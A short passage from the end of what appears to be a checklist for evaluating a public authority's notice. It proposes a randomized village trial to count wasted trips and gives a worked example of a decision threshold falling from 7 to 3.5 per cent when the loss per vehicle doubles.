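6. Do readers decide better with it? The authority can send the notice to half the villages, chosen at random, for a winter and count the wasted trips from each half.
7. Is it still true? If the authority doubles the loss per vehicle, the threshold for 40 vehicles falls from 7 to 3.5 per cent, and somebody has to replace both the recipe and the notice that day.
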